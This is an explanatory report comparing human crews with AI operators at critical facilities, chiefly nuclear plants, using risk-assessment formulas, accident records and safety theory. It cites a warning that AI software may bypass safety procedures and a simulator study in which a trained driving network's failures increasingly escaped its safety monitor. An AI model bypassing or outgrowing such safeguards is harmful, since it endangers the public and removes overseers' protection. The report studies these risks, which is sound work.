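# AI and human operators in critical infrastructure: comparing the risk of major accidents

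## What operators do and what replacing them with AI would mean

Critical infrastructure consists of the facilities and networks whose failure endangers life or interrupts essential services, such as power, water, transport and communications. Operators run most of it from control rooms, where they watch instruments, start and stop equipment and deal with faults. Automatic equipment has done part of this work for decades, and advances in artificial intelligence (AI) may now allow software to take over the operators' part too. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies expect AI to save costs and improve decisions in such facilities, but warn that models can become less accurate over time and that software may bypass safety procedures. Nobody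 has yet settled whether replacing operators with AI would make major accidents more or less frequent.

### The work of a control room

One example is Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant on the California coast with two pressurised water reactors. In each reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the fuel to steam generators. The steam drives a turbine and then flows into a condenser, where seawater cools it back into water.

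On most shifts little goes wrong. Licensed reactor operators read the instruments and work the controls, a senior operator directs them, and colleagues out in the plant check equipment and move valves by hand. The crew starts standby pumps and diesel generators to check that they would run in an emergency. It also decides which equipment the maintenance staff may take out of service and keeps track of what is out, because removing two pieces of equipment at once can leave the reactor without a safeguard, even if removing either one alone would be harmless. The cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons, and the operators dilute it as the fuel burns to hold the power steady. The crew spends much of the shift on logs, procedures and the handover to the next crew.

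Suppose a storm drives kelp onto the screens of the seawater intake. Less seawater reaches the condenser, the pressure inside it rises and an alarm sounds. The operators look up the written procedure for the alarm, send someone to the intake and begin to lower the reactor's power so that the condenser has less steam to handle. They then have to use judgement. If the screens clear, the plant can keep running at reduced power. If the pressure keeps rising, the turbine will shut down automatically, and at high power the reactor will shut down with it. A crew that expects this may shut down the reactor manually first.

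If a pipe carrying the reactor's own cooling water leaks, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with about 6 or 7 per cent of full power. In a reactor of this size that is roughly 200 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if cooling stops. Emergency pumps start automatically, and the crew then works through its emergency procedures. It confirms that the rods are in and that the safety equipment has electricity, finds where the water is going, cools the reactor and lowers its pressure, and decides when it can safely slow the pumps. This can take many hours, and the plant may reach a state that the people who wrote the procedures did not foresee.

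### Three layers between a fault and an accident

Automatic control makes the small corrections at such a plant. Heaters and sprays keep the reactor's water pressure steady, and valves adjust the flow of water into the steam generators to maintain their levels. Operators handle what these controllers cannot correct. A separate protection system shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling when a measurement crosses a set limit, whoever is operating the plant.

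In engineering, a demand is an occasion when an operator or a protection system must act correctly to prevent harm. The human error probability is the chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task on one demand. A crew's failure does not normally cause an accident by itself, because the protection system must also fail or not cover the fault.

The order in which the layers act depends on the event. When kelp collects on the screens, the operators try to keep the plant away from its limits, and the protection system acts only if they fail. After a pipe leak, the protection system acts first, and the operators take over a reactor that has already shut down. Any replacement for the operators would have to do both of these rather different jobs. Emergency shutdowns are rare, so its record would come mostly from ordinary days, and running the plant smoothly on those days is weak evidence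 of competence in the hours after a shutdown.

Layers also fail unnoticed or together. A latent error is a mistake in design, maintenance or management that goes unnoticed until another fault exposes it, such as a technician leaving a valve shut after a test. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several safeguards or facilities at once, as when a flood reaches every standby generator. Designers keep the protection system's sensors and logic as separate from the ordinary controls as they can, so that a single cause is less likely to disable both.

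### Conventional automation and AI operators

Two of the three layers at Diablo Canyon already work without people, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, distinguishes this kind of automation from AI. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 defines automation as a system that acts on a specific task according to pre-defined rules, and gives the reactor protection system as an example. It describes an autonomous system as one in which training an algorithm on data determines both when the system acts and what it does.

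Conventional automation means control by fixed rules that engineers wrote, without machine learning. An AI operator is a system built on machine learning that chooses and carries out control actions a person would otherwise take. An engineer can read the rule that shuts down a reactor at low pressure and test it on either side of the limit. A trained model contains no such rule to read, so engineers have to infer from tests how it will behave in conditions unlike its training data. CISA and its partners say that a model can lose accuracy when a plant's production process changes, and that staff may find its errors hard to diagnose. Large language models, which generate text in response to written prompts, can also give different outputs for the same input, because their developers usually build in some randomness.

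Published accounts often blur the line between AI and conventional automation. The nine agencies use a definition of AI broad enough to include the fixed logic in ordinary industrial controllers. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) found that a US Energy Department summary discussed AI-directed control of energy infrastructure without specifying which type of AI it meant. The word "automatic" doesn't show whether a system uses AI either. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reported that engineers at Purdue University had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States, but a controller can do that with fixed rules alone. Conventional automation's decades of good service are evidence about an AI operator only to the extent that the two would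 fail in similar ways.

### Three degrees of replacement

The NRC staff define five levels of autonomy, from level 0, where a plant uses no AI, to level 4, where the plant runs without human oversight. This report groups them into three degrees of replacement to compare accident rates.

At the lowest degree, AI advises the operator. A model might forecast that the condenser at Diablo Canyon will reach its limit in twenty minutes and recommend a cut in power, and the operator would decide whether to make it. This degree covers the NRC's levels 1 and 2. At level 1, the output cannot affect the plant's safety or control. At level 2 it could, but a person vets each recommendation and carries it out. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a tool of this kind that engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have worked on. The tool combines a program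 that diagnoses faults with generative AI that explains the diagnosis to operators.

At the NRC's level 3, the AI lowers the power itself while an operator supervises and can step in. At level 4, the AI acts alone and also has to handle whatever follows, including a blocked intake that leads to an emergency shutdown.

A plant can be higher on this scale in practice than it is officially. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it, can lead an operator to approve every recommendation, which in effect hands the decision to the system. Supervision can weaken too, since CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. A supervisor who has lost that skill can still press the stop button but may be little help afterwards.

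American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators have agreed on principles that classify AI systems by how independently they act and how serious a failure would be, according to slides from the NRC. Software that cleans the intake screens by itself may pose less danger than software that only advises on emergency cooling. Both factors affect how much an applicant must prove in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

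### US nuclear plants in late 2026

Nearly all of the 94 US reactors were offered AI tools in 2026, and most accepted. These figures come from an October report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) reproduces in part. The two main products are large language models whose output goes to people and which, in the magazine's words, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

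AI tools in the nuclear industry mainly handle documents. Diablo Canyon, the first nuclear plant to use AI according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), used it to help comply with regulations. In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, was available across the North American fleet after a six-month pilot. Staff can ask it questions in plain language and get answers that cite source records, or search reports of past events at other plants. A troubleshooting function is still in development. The company's chief executive told Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that the aim was to help workers do more and never to replace them. A supplier has an interest in telling its customers' workers this, but it matches what the product does. A competitor,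 Nuclearn, reports more than 65 US partners for tools that search plant records and speed up filings. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that an Energy Department team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that normally takes four to six weeks.

On the three-degree scale this is advice, most of it given at some distance from the reactor. It can still affect accidents, because operators act on procedures, maintenance records and lessons from earlier events. An assistant that overlooks a relevant event or garbles a maintenance instruction could introduce a latent error without any connection to the controls. It could also help an engineer find a latent error that a keyword search would have missed.

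A few projects come closer to reactor operation. The American Nuclear Society reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency gave a 2025 award to Blue Wave AI Labs and two utilities for software that forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors. Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are adding AI to the simulators on which operators train, according to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*. The most ambitious project is Idaho National Laboratory's PROMETHEUS, a plan to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI, which POWER Magazine covered in February 2026 in *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. The regulator, the NRC, is still working out its approach, and in September 2026 it held a public workshop that covered progress on regulatory and technical considerations for AI across the sector.

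Other industries use machine learning closer to the physical process. CISA and its partners note that some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads. AI has also directly controlled equipment at an ENEOS chemical plant in Japan. In 2024, however, Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI in the systems that monitor or control physical equipment, and they attributed the limited use of older kinds of AI there partly to fear of errors. There is no operating record for an AI operator at American power reactors, so evidence about one has to come from models, simulators and other industries.

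### Accidents, outages and the rate that matters

A major accident causes deaths, serious injury, a large release of dangerous material or large physical damage, while an outage only interrupts service. Discussions of AI often mention the two together. CISA and its partners list reduced safety and reduced availability as effects of the same faults, and *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) gives an example of a failed AI control system in which the power goes out and the pipes run dry.

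At a nuclear plant, outages and the risk of an accident can move in opposite directions. When the protection system shuts down the reactor to avoid something worse, the plant stops producing electricity. A cautious operator who stops the reactor at the first sign of trouble with the condenser will cause more outages than a bold one. An AI operator trained to keep the plant on line might cause fewer outages but run the plant closer to its limits.

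Outages are also far more common than major accidents, so they dominate any combined count. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of plants has 500 unplanned shutdowns and one major accident over a given period. An AI operator that halved the shutdowns and doubled the accidents would cut the total from 501 events to 252, and a report that counted both as "incidents" would show about half as many. Perceived risk is the risk people believe an activity carries, whatever the measured or modelled rate. The same imbalance may affect it, because customers notice a blackout but cannot tell when a reactor has come near its limits.

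The boundary is less clear for networks. A blackout that kills hospital patients is a major accident under this definition. An outage can also be the first fault at another site. For example, a nuclear plant that loses grid power has to cool its fuel with standby generators. Engineers call it a cascade when each failure overloads other parts or sends them a false signal, making them fail in turn.

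The quantity to compare is therefore the accident rate, meaning major accidents per unit of exposure, such as a year of one facility's operation, a train-kilometre or a vehicle-mile. It belongs to the whole facility under a given arrangement of people, software and protection. An operator's error rate is only one ingredient. For a single kind of fault, the relation in its simplest form is

accident rate = f × p × q

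where f is the number of demands per year, p is the chance that the operator fails on a demand, and q is the chance that the protection system then fails as well. The facility's rate is the sum over all kinds of fault.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a crew faces one demand a year and fails once in 100 times, and that the protection system fails in one in 10,000 of those cases. The result is one accident in a million years. Suppose an AI operator then replaces the crew and fails only once in 1,000 demands, but mainly when a false sensor reading also misleads the protection system, so that q rises to one in 100. Accidents would be ten times more frequent even though the operator fails a tenth as often. Other figures could just as easily favor the AI. An AI operator no better than the crew on each demand would still lower the accident rate if it noticed faults early enough to prevent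 half of the demands.

Replacing operators with AI would change more than the three numbers in that formula. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, US guidance on control rooms includes methods for keeping the air clean and radiation low for the people inside, and regulators might refocus it on protecting equipment if plants ran fully autonomously. A plant built to the refocused guidance might have no room where a crew could take control. Its accident rate would have to include the emergencies in which a crew would have taken over.

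## Risk models: when replacement would lower the accident rate

AI operators have no operating record at reactors, so nobody can estimate their accident rate by counting accidents. Core damage is also too rare for a count to mean much, so since the 1970s engineers have calculated its rate using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They break an accident into steps, estimate how often each step goes wrong and combine the estimates. The same method can compare a human crew with an AI operator, and the result depends heavily on how often an operator's failure also defeats the protection system.

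### From a disturbance to an accident

The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* divides risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts begin with the outcome they want to prevent, which at a nuclear plant is usually damage to the fuel in the core. Core damage wrecks the reactor, so it is a major accident even if no radioactivity escapes. Analysts then list the initiating events that could lead there, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how many times a year each occurs.

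Analysts draw an event tree for each initiating event. The tree forks wherever a system or an operator has to do something, with one branch for success and one for failure, and every path ends in either a safe recovery or core damage. To get the frequency of a path, analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch. They estimate the probabilities for equipment with fault trees, which show, for example, which combinations of broken valves, motors and power supplies would disable a pump. For people, they use human reliability analysis, which takes account of training, procedures and conditions at the time. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 already included operators' errors in its event trees (Wen, 2023, *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*).

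*PRA Nuclear Power Safety* (Lochbaum, 2016), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives an example with failure rates inflated for readability. A reactor loses its normal water supply, and any one of five other pumping systems could replace it. These systems fail 95, 26, 12, 32 and 28 per cent of the time. The core is damaged only if all five fail, so multiplying the rates gives the chance of damage, about 0.3 per cent. If maintenance staff have taken the third system out of service, the chance rises to about 2.2 per cent.

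Multiplying in this way is correct only if the systems fail independently. Suppose one in 100 losses of water has a cause, such as a flood, that also disables all five systems. The chance of core damage then rises from 0.3 to about 1.3 per cent, although no system has become less reliable in the other 99 cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, compares this kind of dependence to that between storms and lightning. Either can occur without the other, but they often occur together and do more damage when they do. Risk models often leave such dependence out.

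The omission can matter a great deal. Wen modelled a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could explode if its pressure control failed. A standard industrial method multiplies the failure chances of four layers of protection: the automatic controller (1 in 100), an operator responding to an alarm (1 in 10), the automatic shutdown (1 in 100) and a manual shutdown (1 in 100). The chance that all four fail is then one in 10 million. Wen also used a Bayesian network, a model in which the chance of one failure can depend on another, and got a chance 76 to 1,100 times as high. Part of that gap comes from different failure data, some of it expert judgement, rather than from dependence. The "AI" in the title is almost entirely conventional automation, and Wen left machine-learning controllers for later work.

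### A formula for comparing operators

A simple event tree can describe the kelp problem at Diablo Canyon. The operator either lowers the power in time or fails to. If the operator fails, the protection system either shuts the reactor down or also fails, in which case an accident follows. A real reactor has further defences, but these steps are enough to compare two operators.

The tree needs one more fork, because some operator failures take the protection system down with them. With that added, the formula is

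accident rate = (f + g) × p × [b + (1 − b) × q]

Here f is the number of disturbances a year that would occur under any operator, g is the number that the particular operator adds, and p is again the operator's chance of failing on a demand. A share b of those failures also defeats the protection system, either by disabling it or by taking the plant into a condition that the system does not cover. In the remaining cases, the protection system fails independently of the operator with probability q. The square bracket is therefore the chance that nothing stops the accident once the operator has failed. In the simpler formula f × p × q, q stood for the whole bracket.

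All the figures in the table below are invented. In every row, there is one existing disturbance a year (f = 1) and the protection system fails one time in 1,000 (q = 0.001).

| Operator | g | p | b | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human crew that never defeats the protection system | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.00001 |
| AI operator | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.000011 |
| Human crew that sometimes defeats the protection system | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00011 |
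| AI operator that adds one disturbance a year | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.000022 |

As in the earlier example, the AI operator in the second row errs a tenth as often as the crew in the first row but has more accidents, because a larger share of its failures get past the protection system. About 11 in 1,000 of the AI's failures do, ten of them because of b, compared with one in 1,000 of the crew's.

To find the break-even point, set the AI's rate equal to the crew's 0.00001. With p at 0.001, the bracket must then equal 0.01, so

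b + (1 − b) × 0.001 = 0.01

which gives b of about 0.009. The AI is safer than this crew if fewer than nine in 1,000 of its failures also defeat the protection system, and more dangerous if more do.

However, the comparison assumes that the crew's b is zero, and people disable protection systems too. If the crew's b is 0.01, the same as the AI's, the crew's accident rate rises to about 0.00011, ten times the AI's. The two rates are equal if the crew defeats the protection system in just one failure out of 10,000. Arguing from this model that AI would be more dangerous therefore requires evidence of a real difference in b between software and people. A low b for the AI isn't enough to show that it would be safer, either, if the crew's is far lower.

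The accident rate rises in proportion to any extra disturbances the operator causes. An AI operator that causes one a year, perhaps by adjusting a valve that a crew would have left alone, doubles the number of demands and so doubles its accident rate. Its rate is then about twice that of the crew with b = 0, but still a fifth of that of the crew with b = 0.01. The break-even b against the better crew falls from 0.009 to 0.004. An operator that prevents disturbances has a negative g. With g at −0.5, the AI's rate would halve to about 0.0000055, which is lower than either crew's.

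The formula probably underestimates the accident rate of an operator that causes disturbances itself, because it applies the same p to every disturbance. An AI that opens the wrong valve because it has misjudged the state of the plant may keep misjudging it, and so fail to correct the resulting disturbance. If it causes only one such disturbance every ten years but fails to correct half of them, these alone would cause 0.00055 accidents a year, fifty times the rate in the second row. The same can happen to a person who has misunderstood a fault, though a colleague on the shift may interpret it differently.

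Better protection equipment helps the crew more than the AI. If engineers cut q from 0.001 to 0.0001, the crew with b = 0 has a tenth as many accidents, while the AI's rate falls by only 8 per cent because most of its accidents do not depend on q. Improving the protection system's own reliability cannot bring an operator's accident rate below (f + g) × p × b.

The calculation is more favorable to the AI after a pipe leak, when the operator takes over from the protection system and a failure by either one can damage the core. With one such leak in 1,000 years and the same values of p and q, the crew would have about 0.000011 accidents a year and the AI 0.000002. The AI's lower p matters much more here because no automatic system can make up for the operator's failure. But a p of 0.001 is a much more optimistic assumption for an emergency that nobody foresaw than for kelp on an intake screen.

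A full risk assessment adds up the risk from many possible paths to an accident, and even a perfect operator could remove only those on which the operator fails. Similarly, in one assessment that Lochbaum describes, perfectly reliable emergency diesel generators would cut the frequency of core damage by slightly more than 25 per cent, because most of the risk lies on other paths.

### How an operator's failure defeats the protection system

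The most obvious source of b is a shared sensor. If a pressure gauge on the condenser sticks at a normal reading, and both the operator and the protection system rely on it, the operator does not change the power and the protection system does not trip. A human crew may have other evidence, such as a phone call from a colleague at the intake. Wen notes that sensors supply limited information about a few fixed quantities, while people can draw on many sources. An AI operator that reads only the plant's instruments would lack that other evidence unless engineers gave it cameras, microphones or people it could send to look.

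Shared settings have a similar effect. Suppose an engineer miscalculates a temperature limit and the plant uses it in both the protection system and the simulator where the AI operator trains. The AI would learn to run the plant up to the wrong limit, because doing so would produce more power without a penalty. The protection system would then trip too late. A crew that trained on the same simulator might pick up the same habit, although experienced operators sometimes keep a margin that no document requires.

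Operators may also have the authority to bypass protection. Crews need to block parts of it for tests and maintenance, but they sometimes override it because they have misread the plant, as the crew at Three Mile Island did in 1979 when it cut back emergency cooling. Designers could remove one source of b by giving an AI operator no connection that lets it bypass protection, though somebody would still have to approve bypasses for maintenance. *InSight-R* (2025), a study of human error at nuclear plants, argues that people are always present in supposedly unmanned plants, though less visible, so some of the human b would remain after the crew was replaced.

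Even an operator with separate sensors and no authority over the protection system can have a high b. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this in a driving simulator. A neural network learned to drive a car. A safety monitor without machine learning scanned the road with a laser that the network did not use, and braked if it detected an imminent crash. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, with and without the monitor.

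With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road and no monitor, the second version crashed 0.69 times per kilometre and the fifth 0.51 times, or 26 per cent less often. The monitor prevented 75 per cent of the second version's crashes but only 60 per cent of the fifth's. With the monitor switched on, the fifth version therefore crashed 18 per cent more often than the second. Training had taught the network to handle situations in which the monitor had previously prevented crashes, so a larger share of the remaining failures were ones that the monitor could not stop. In the formula, p fell by about a quarter while the term in brackets rose from 0.25 to 0.40.

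With the monitor, the fifth version was less safe than the second at every traffic level, though still safer than the first. An analyst who assumed that the monitor worked as well for the fifth version as for the second would have underestimated the crash rate by 39 per cent. Terrosi and colleagues used a crude and extremely unsafe car, and they present the result as proof that the effect can happen, without estimating how often it would. A reactor's protection system also has a simpler job than a car's, because it acts when a few measurements cross fixed limits. Even so, engineers can't simply measure p for a new AI operator and multiply it by the protection system's failure rate under the human crew. They would have to test the AI operator and the protection system together, and repeat the tests after every retraining.

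Engineers can lower b by adding a second protection system with a different design. Zhan and Zhang, of the Shanghai Nuclear Engineering Research and Design Institute, describe the AP1000 reactor's Diverse Actuation System, which can shut down the reactor and start safety equipment if the main protection system does not. It takes over only some of the main system's functions, which they chose using a risk assessment. Such a backup helps when the main system's electronics have a fault, but would help less if an operator had led the plant into a condition neither system covers.

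### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that safeguards of this sort could ever be enough. In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classed technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads quickly to the next, with little slack to stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand its failures even if they can't prevent them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled.

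According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, nothing people build is perfect, so they add alarms, buffers and spare equipment. Sooner or later two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, combine in a way nobody anticipated. The combination defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators, and tight coupling spreads the damage before they can work out what has happened. Such an accident is "normal" in that the system makes it inevitable, even if it is very rare.

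Perrow also argues that more redundancy is not the cure, because every added safeguard makes the system more complex and creates new ways to fail. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) applies this point to power grids. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had put inside the reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

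Researchers on what they called high-reliability organisations took the opposite view. They studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, the management of electricity grids and firefighting teams, and suggested that some complex and tightly coupled systems run for years with very few accidents. They credited four habits:

- leaders who put safety and performance first, with agreement throughout the organisation;
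- a culture of reliability that combines central control with local initiative;
- learning from accidents and near misses; and
- heavy use of redundancy, including people who check one another.

*Organizing for Reliability* quotes one of these researchers, Karl Weick, recalling that Perrow's proposal "encouraged counterpoint".

Dulac and colleagues think both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers are wrong. They say Perrow considered redundancy and little else, when engineers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify a design or loosen the coupling between its parts. They also say the organisations the high-reliability researchers studied were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors so that there is time to correct a mistake. Landing on an aircraft carrier, meanwhile, has a rather high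 accident rate.

The objection is strong for air traffic control but weaker for electricity. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, the power grid is tightly coupled by Perrow's definition, since a disturbance in Atlanta can show up in measurements in Albany. The high-reliability researchers studied grid operators, so at least one of their cases counts as a tightly coupled system that people have run reliably for long periods. This is some evidence that major accidents in such systems are not inevitable, though a good record over a few decades can't rule out an accident that Perrow would expect only once in a century.

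Perrow's argument is mainly about b in the formula. Unexpected interactions are cases in which the operator's failure and the protection system's failure turn out to be related, and an analyst who draws the tree in advance will set b too low. Redundancy raises a further problem, because equipment that engineers add to lower q may increase g or b instead, as the zirconium did. The high-reliability researchers focus mostly on p and g, which they believe good organisations can keep very low, and their emphasis on redundancy implies that b can be low too. Dulac and colleagues would focus on lowering f and b, through designs with fewer disturbances and fewer links between parts. They rank protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to improve safety.

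The dispute doesn't favour either kind of operator outright. Perrow saw a dilemma in plants that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling calls for fast, central decisions based on a view of the whole system, while complexity calls for judgement by people close to the equipment, and no organisation is good at both. An AI operator might be, since one program could read every instrument and respond within a second. But the program's training data is unlikely to include an interaction that no designer anticipated, and responding quickly to a misunderstood fault can do more harm than responding slowly.

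If the high-reliability researchers are right, however, a crew's low p is partly due to the organisation around it. Operators report near misses, question one another and pass on what they learn. A plant that dismissed its crew would need another way to do this, and a comparison between one operator and one AI model would not account for that loss.

### Missing branches and unmeasured values

An event tree contains only the failures that its makers thought of. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, observe that no known method of hazard analysis guarantees a complete list. They favour a method that looks for four kinds of unsafe action by a controller: leaving out a needed action, taking an unneeded one, acting at the wrong time, and acting for the wrong length of time. An operator dealing with a leak could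 fail to start a pump, start one that makes matters worse, start the right pump too late or stop it too soon. The single fork marked "operator fails" covers all four, but they may have very different values of b. If a pump never starts, the protection system can still act, but a pump that an operator wrongly stops may be part of the protection.

Barrett and colleagues also point out that a system can come to harm while every component works as intended. They discuss AI in general and set aside automated AI controllers, which are the concern here, but their point still applies. An AI operator that follows its training in conditions its trainers did not imagine can cause harm without any broken part for a fault tree to represent.

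Another difficulty with using fault trees for neural networks is that the networks have no parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with a power network, which an analyst can divide into generators, lines and breakers before looking up how often each fails and combining the rates. A trained network may also change with every update, and the paper compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. The paper is about general-purpose AI, and a plant could avoid much of the difficulty with updates by freezing its model and retesting it before each change. The failure rates would still be missing, and the paper recommends estimates in broad bands, such as powers of ten, where data are scarce.

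Nobody has measured p or b for an AI operator at a working plant. The nearest results come from simulations. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) describes a model that learned to control a simulated reactor, and claims the "complete elimination of catastrophic tail risk". It defines a severe failure as a run in which the reactor's power ended more than 10 per cent from its target. This is a useful test of control, but missing a power target is very different from failing on a safety demand, and the count gives no value for b. For human crews, researchers have measured error probabilities in simulators, but figures for how often a crew's error also defeats the protection system are much harder to find.

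PRA analysts can handle uncertain inputs by running the calculation thousands of times with different values and reporting a range. The NRC says that a regulator can demand larger safety margins when the range is wide. For an AI operator, the range would be very wide. If p stays at the invented value of 0.001 and b is known only to lie between 0.0001 and 0.1, the AI could be anywhere from nine times safer than the crew with b = 0 to ten times more dangerous. Testing could narrow this range, but slowly. With p at 0.001 and b at 0.01, a simulator would have to present about 100,000 demands, on average, for each failure that also defeated the protection system.

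## Accident records: what human operators cause and what they prevent

People often say that human error causes 70 to 90 per cent of accidents. That figure counts mistakes by designers, maintenance staff and managers as well as control-room crews, so replacing the crews could remove only some of the errors. The figure also comes from accident records, which leave out most of the occasions when operators prevented an accident.

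### Where the 70 to 90 per cent comes from

*The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) reports the usual claim, an estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, ships and nuclear plants are a "direct or indirect consequence" of human error. "Indirect" covers almost any mistake by anyone. The paper gives a figure of 90 per cent for nuclear plants and cites a finding that human error aggravated the ten leading nuclear accidents, which is a weaker claim than that it caused them. It also reports that human actions account for only 20 to 30 per cent of system failures across all industries.

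An early version of the claim dates from the 1930s, when the American insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich attributed 88 per cent of workers' injuries to their own unsafe acts. Ludwig (2011), in *A message that kills cultures*, complains that this number has let investigators record "worker error" as the root cause of an incident. A critic in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* recalls an insurance broker telling managers in a sales pitch that unsafe acts cause 85 to 95 per cent of accidents.

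In shipping, 80 per cent of accidents are usually attributed to human error. Wróbel's *Searching for the origins of the myth* (2021) set out to trace this figure. An article on Encyclopedia.pub shows how such a figure can arise. Its basic breakdown of ship accidents attributes 67.1 per cent of causes to human action. For the same accidents, the share rises to more than 81 per cent when the human causes behind equipment failures, hazardous materials and other vessels are included.

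The equivalent figure for road collisions is 94 per cent. Green points out in *Accident Statistics on Driver Error* that the US road safety agency describes driver error as "involved" in that share of collisions, and he thinks such figures grossly inflate the real contribution of error. If a driver brakes too late at a badly designed junction, for example, driver error is involved, but the junction's design also contributes to the crash.

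The way investigators choose causes raises the figure further. Rasmussen (1999) reports that analyses of industrial accidents have often found human error to be a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, but he questions this view of accidents. He notes that investigators normally find several errors and faults, because a hazardous plant has several defences. They then typically name an error by somebody close to the event, such as a pilot, process operator or train driver, as the root cause. Hindsight also contributes, and Woods, Johannesen and colleagues discuss in *Behind Human Error* how knowing the outcome affects which actions people call errors.

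Even a carefully measured share of accidents would not show how well operators perform. Suppose, using invented figures, that operators cause 20 accidents in a decade and equipment causes 80. Engineers then improve the equipment so that it causes only five in the next decade. The operators' share rises from 20 to 80 per cent, although they perform exactly as before and there are 75 fewer accidents. Sidney Dekker's chapter *You Can’t Count Errors* rejects a related idea as a myth, that 70 per cent is the distance left to full safety, and credits the point to Richard Cook. Comparing human operators with an AI operator requires failure rates per demand, which cannot be calculated from a share of accidents alone.

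### Errors at US nuclear plants

The NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (NUREG/CR-6753, 2002) separates operators' errors from other people's. Researchers at what is now Idaho National Laboratory started from an NRC programme that looks for events that could have led to core damage. They took events from 1992 to 1997 in which the calculated chance of core damage was more than one in 100,000 and added two later ones, for a total of 48. Eleven had no direct human action as a root cause. For the other 37, the team used the plants' and inspectors' reports to list every human error.

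Of the 270 errors found, 220 were latent and 50 were active. An active error starts an event or occurs during the response to it. Every event involved more than one error, and half involved five or more. Most of the errors were minor and could not have caused an event alone.

| Where the error arose | Latent errors | Active errors | Share of the 37 events affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 31 | 41 | 54% |
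| Design and design changes | 67 | 3 | 81% |
| Maintenance | 54 | 4 | 76% |
| Procedures | 25 | 1 | 38% |
| Failure to correct or learn from known problems | 33 | 0 | 41% |
| Management and supervision | 10 | 1 | 30% |

These records can yield very different figures for human error. People contributed to 37 of the 48 events, or 77 per cent, which is within the familiar range. Operations staff made errors in about 20 events, or 42 per cent. Their active errors, the closest match to what people usually mean by operator error, made up 41 of the 270 errors, or 15 per cent. Some of these will have occurred outside the control room, because the category includes staff who operate equipment elsewhere in the plant.

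The sample also leans towards human error because the researchers chose well-documented events in which people were likely to have had a noticeable influence, and they say that this skews the results. In the 23 events they analysed with risk models, they counted a component's failure as entirely human if, for example, poor maintenance had made it more likely. The NRC report gives 62 per cent as the average human contribution to the added risk, although the values in its table average 92 per cent, and neither figure measures control-room performance.

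The event with the highest calculated risk, at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in January 1996, resembles the kelp problem at Diablo Canyon. Frazil ice, which forms as small crystals in very cold moving water, froze the intake screens and threatened the supply of cooling water for the plant's safety equipment. The line meant to warm the intake was inadequately designed. Engineers had not properly tested the assumptions about ice in the operators' documents, and the plant had not responded to industry notices. The operators then failed to recognise the ice, and they declared equipment fit for use without finding out what had gone wrong with it. Using their model, the researchers estimated the chance of core damage at about one in 200.

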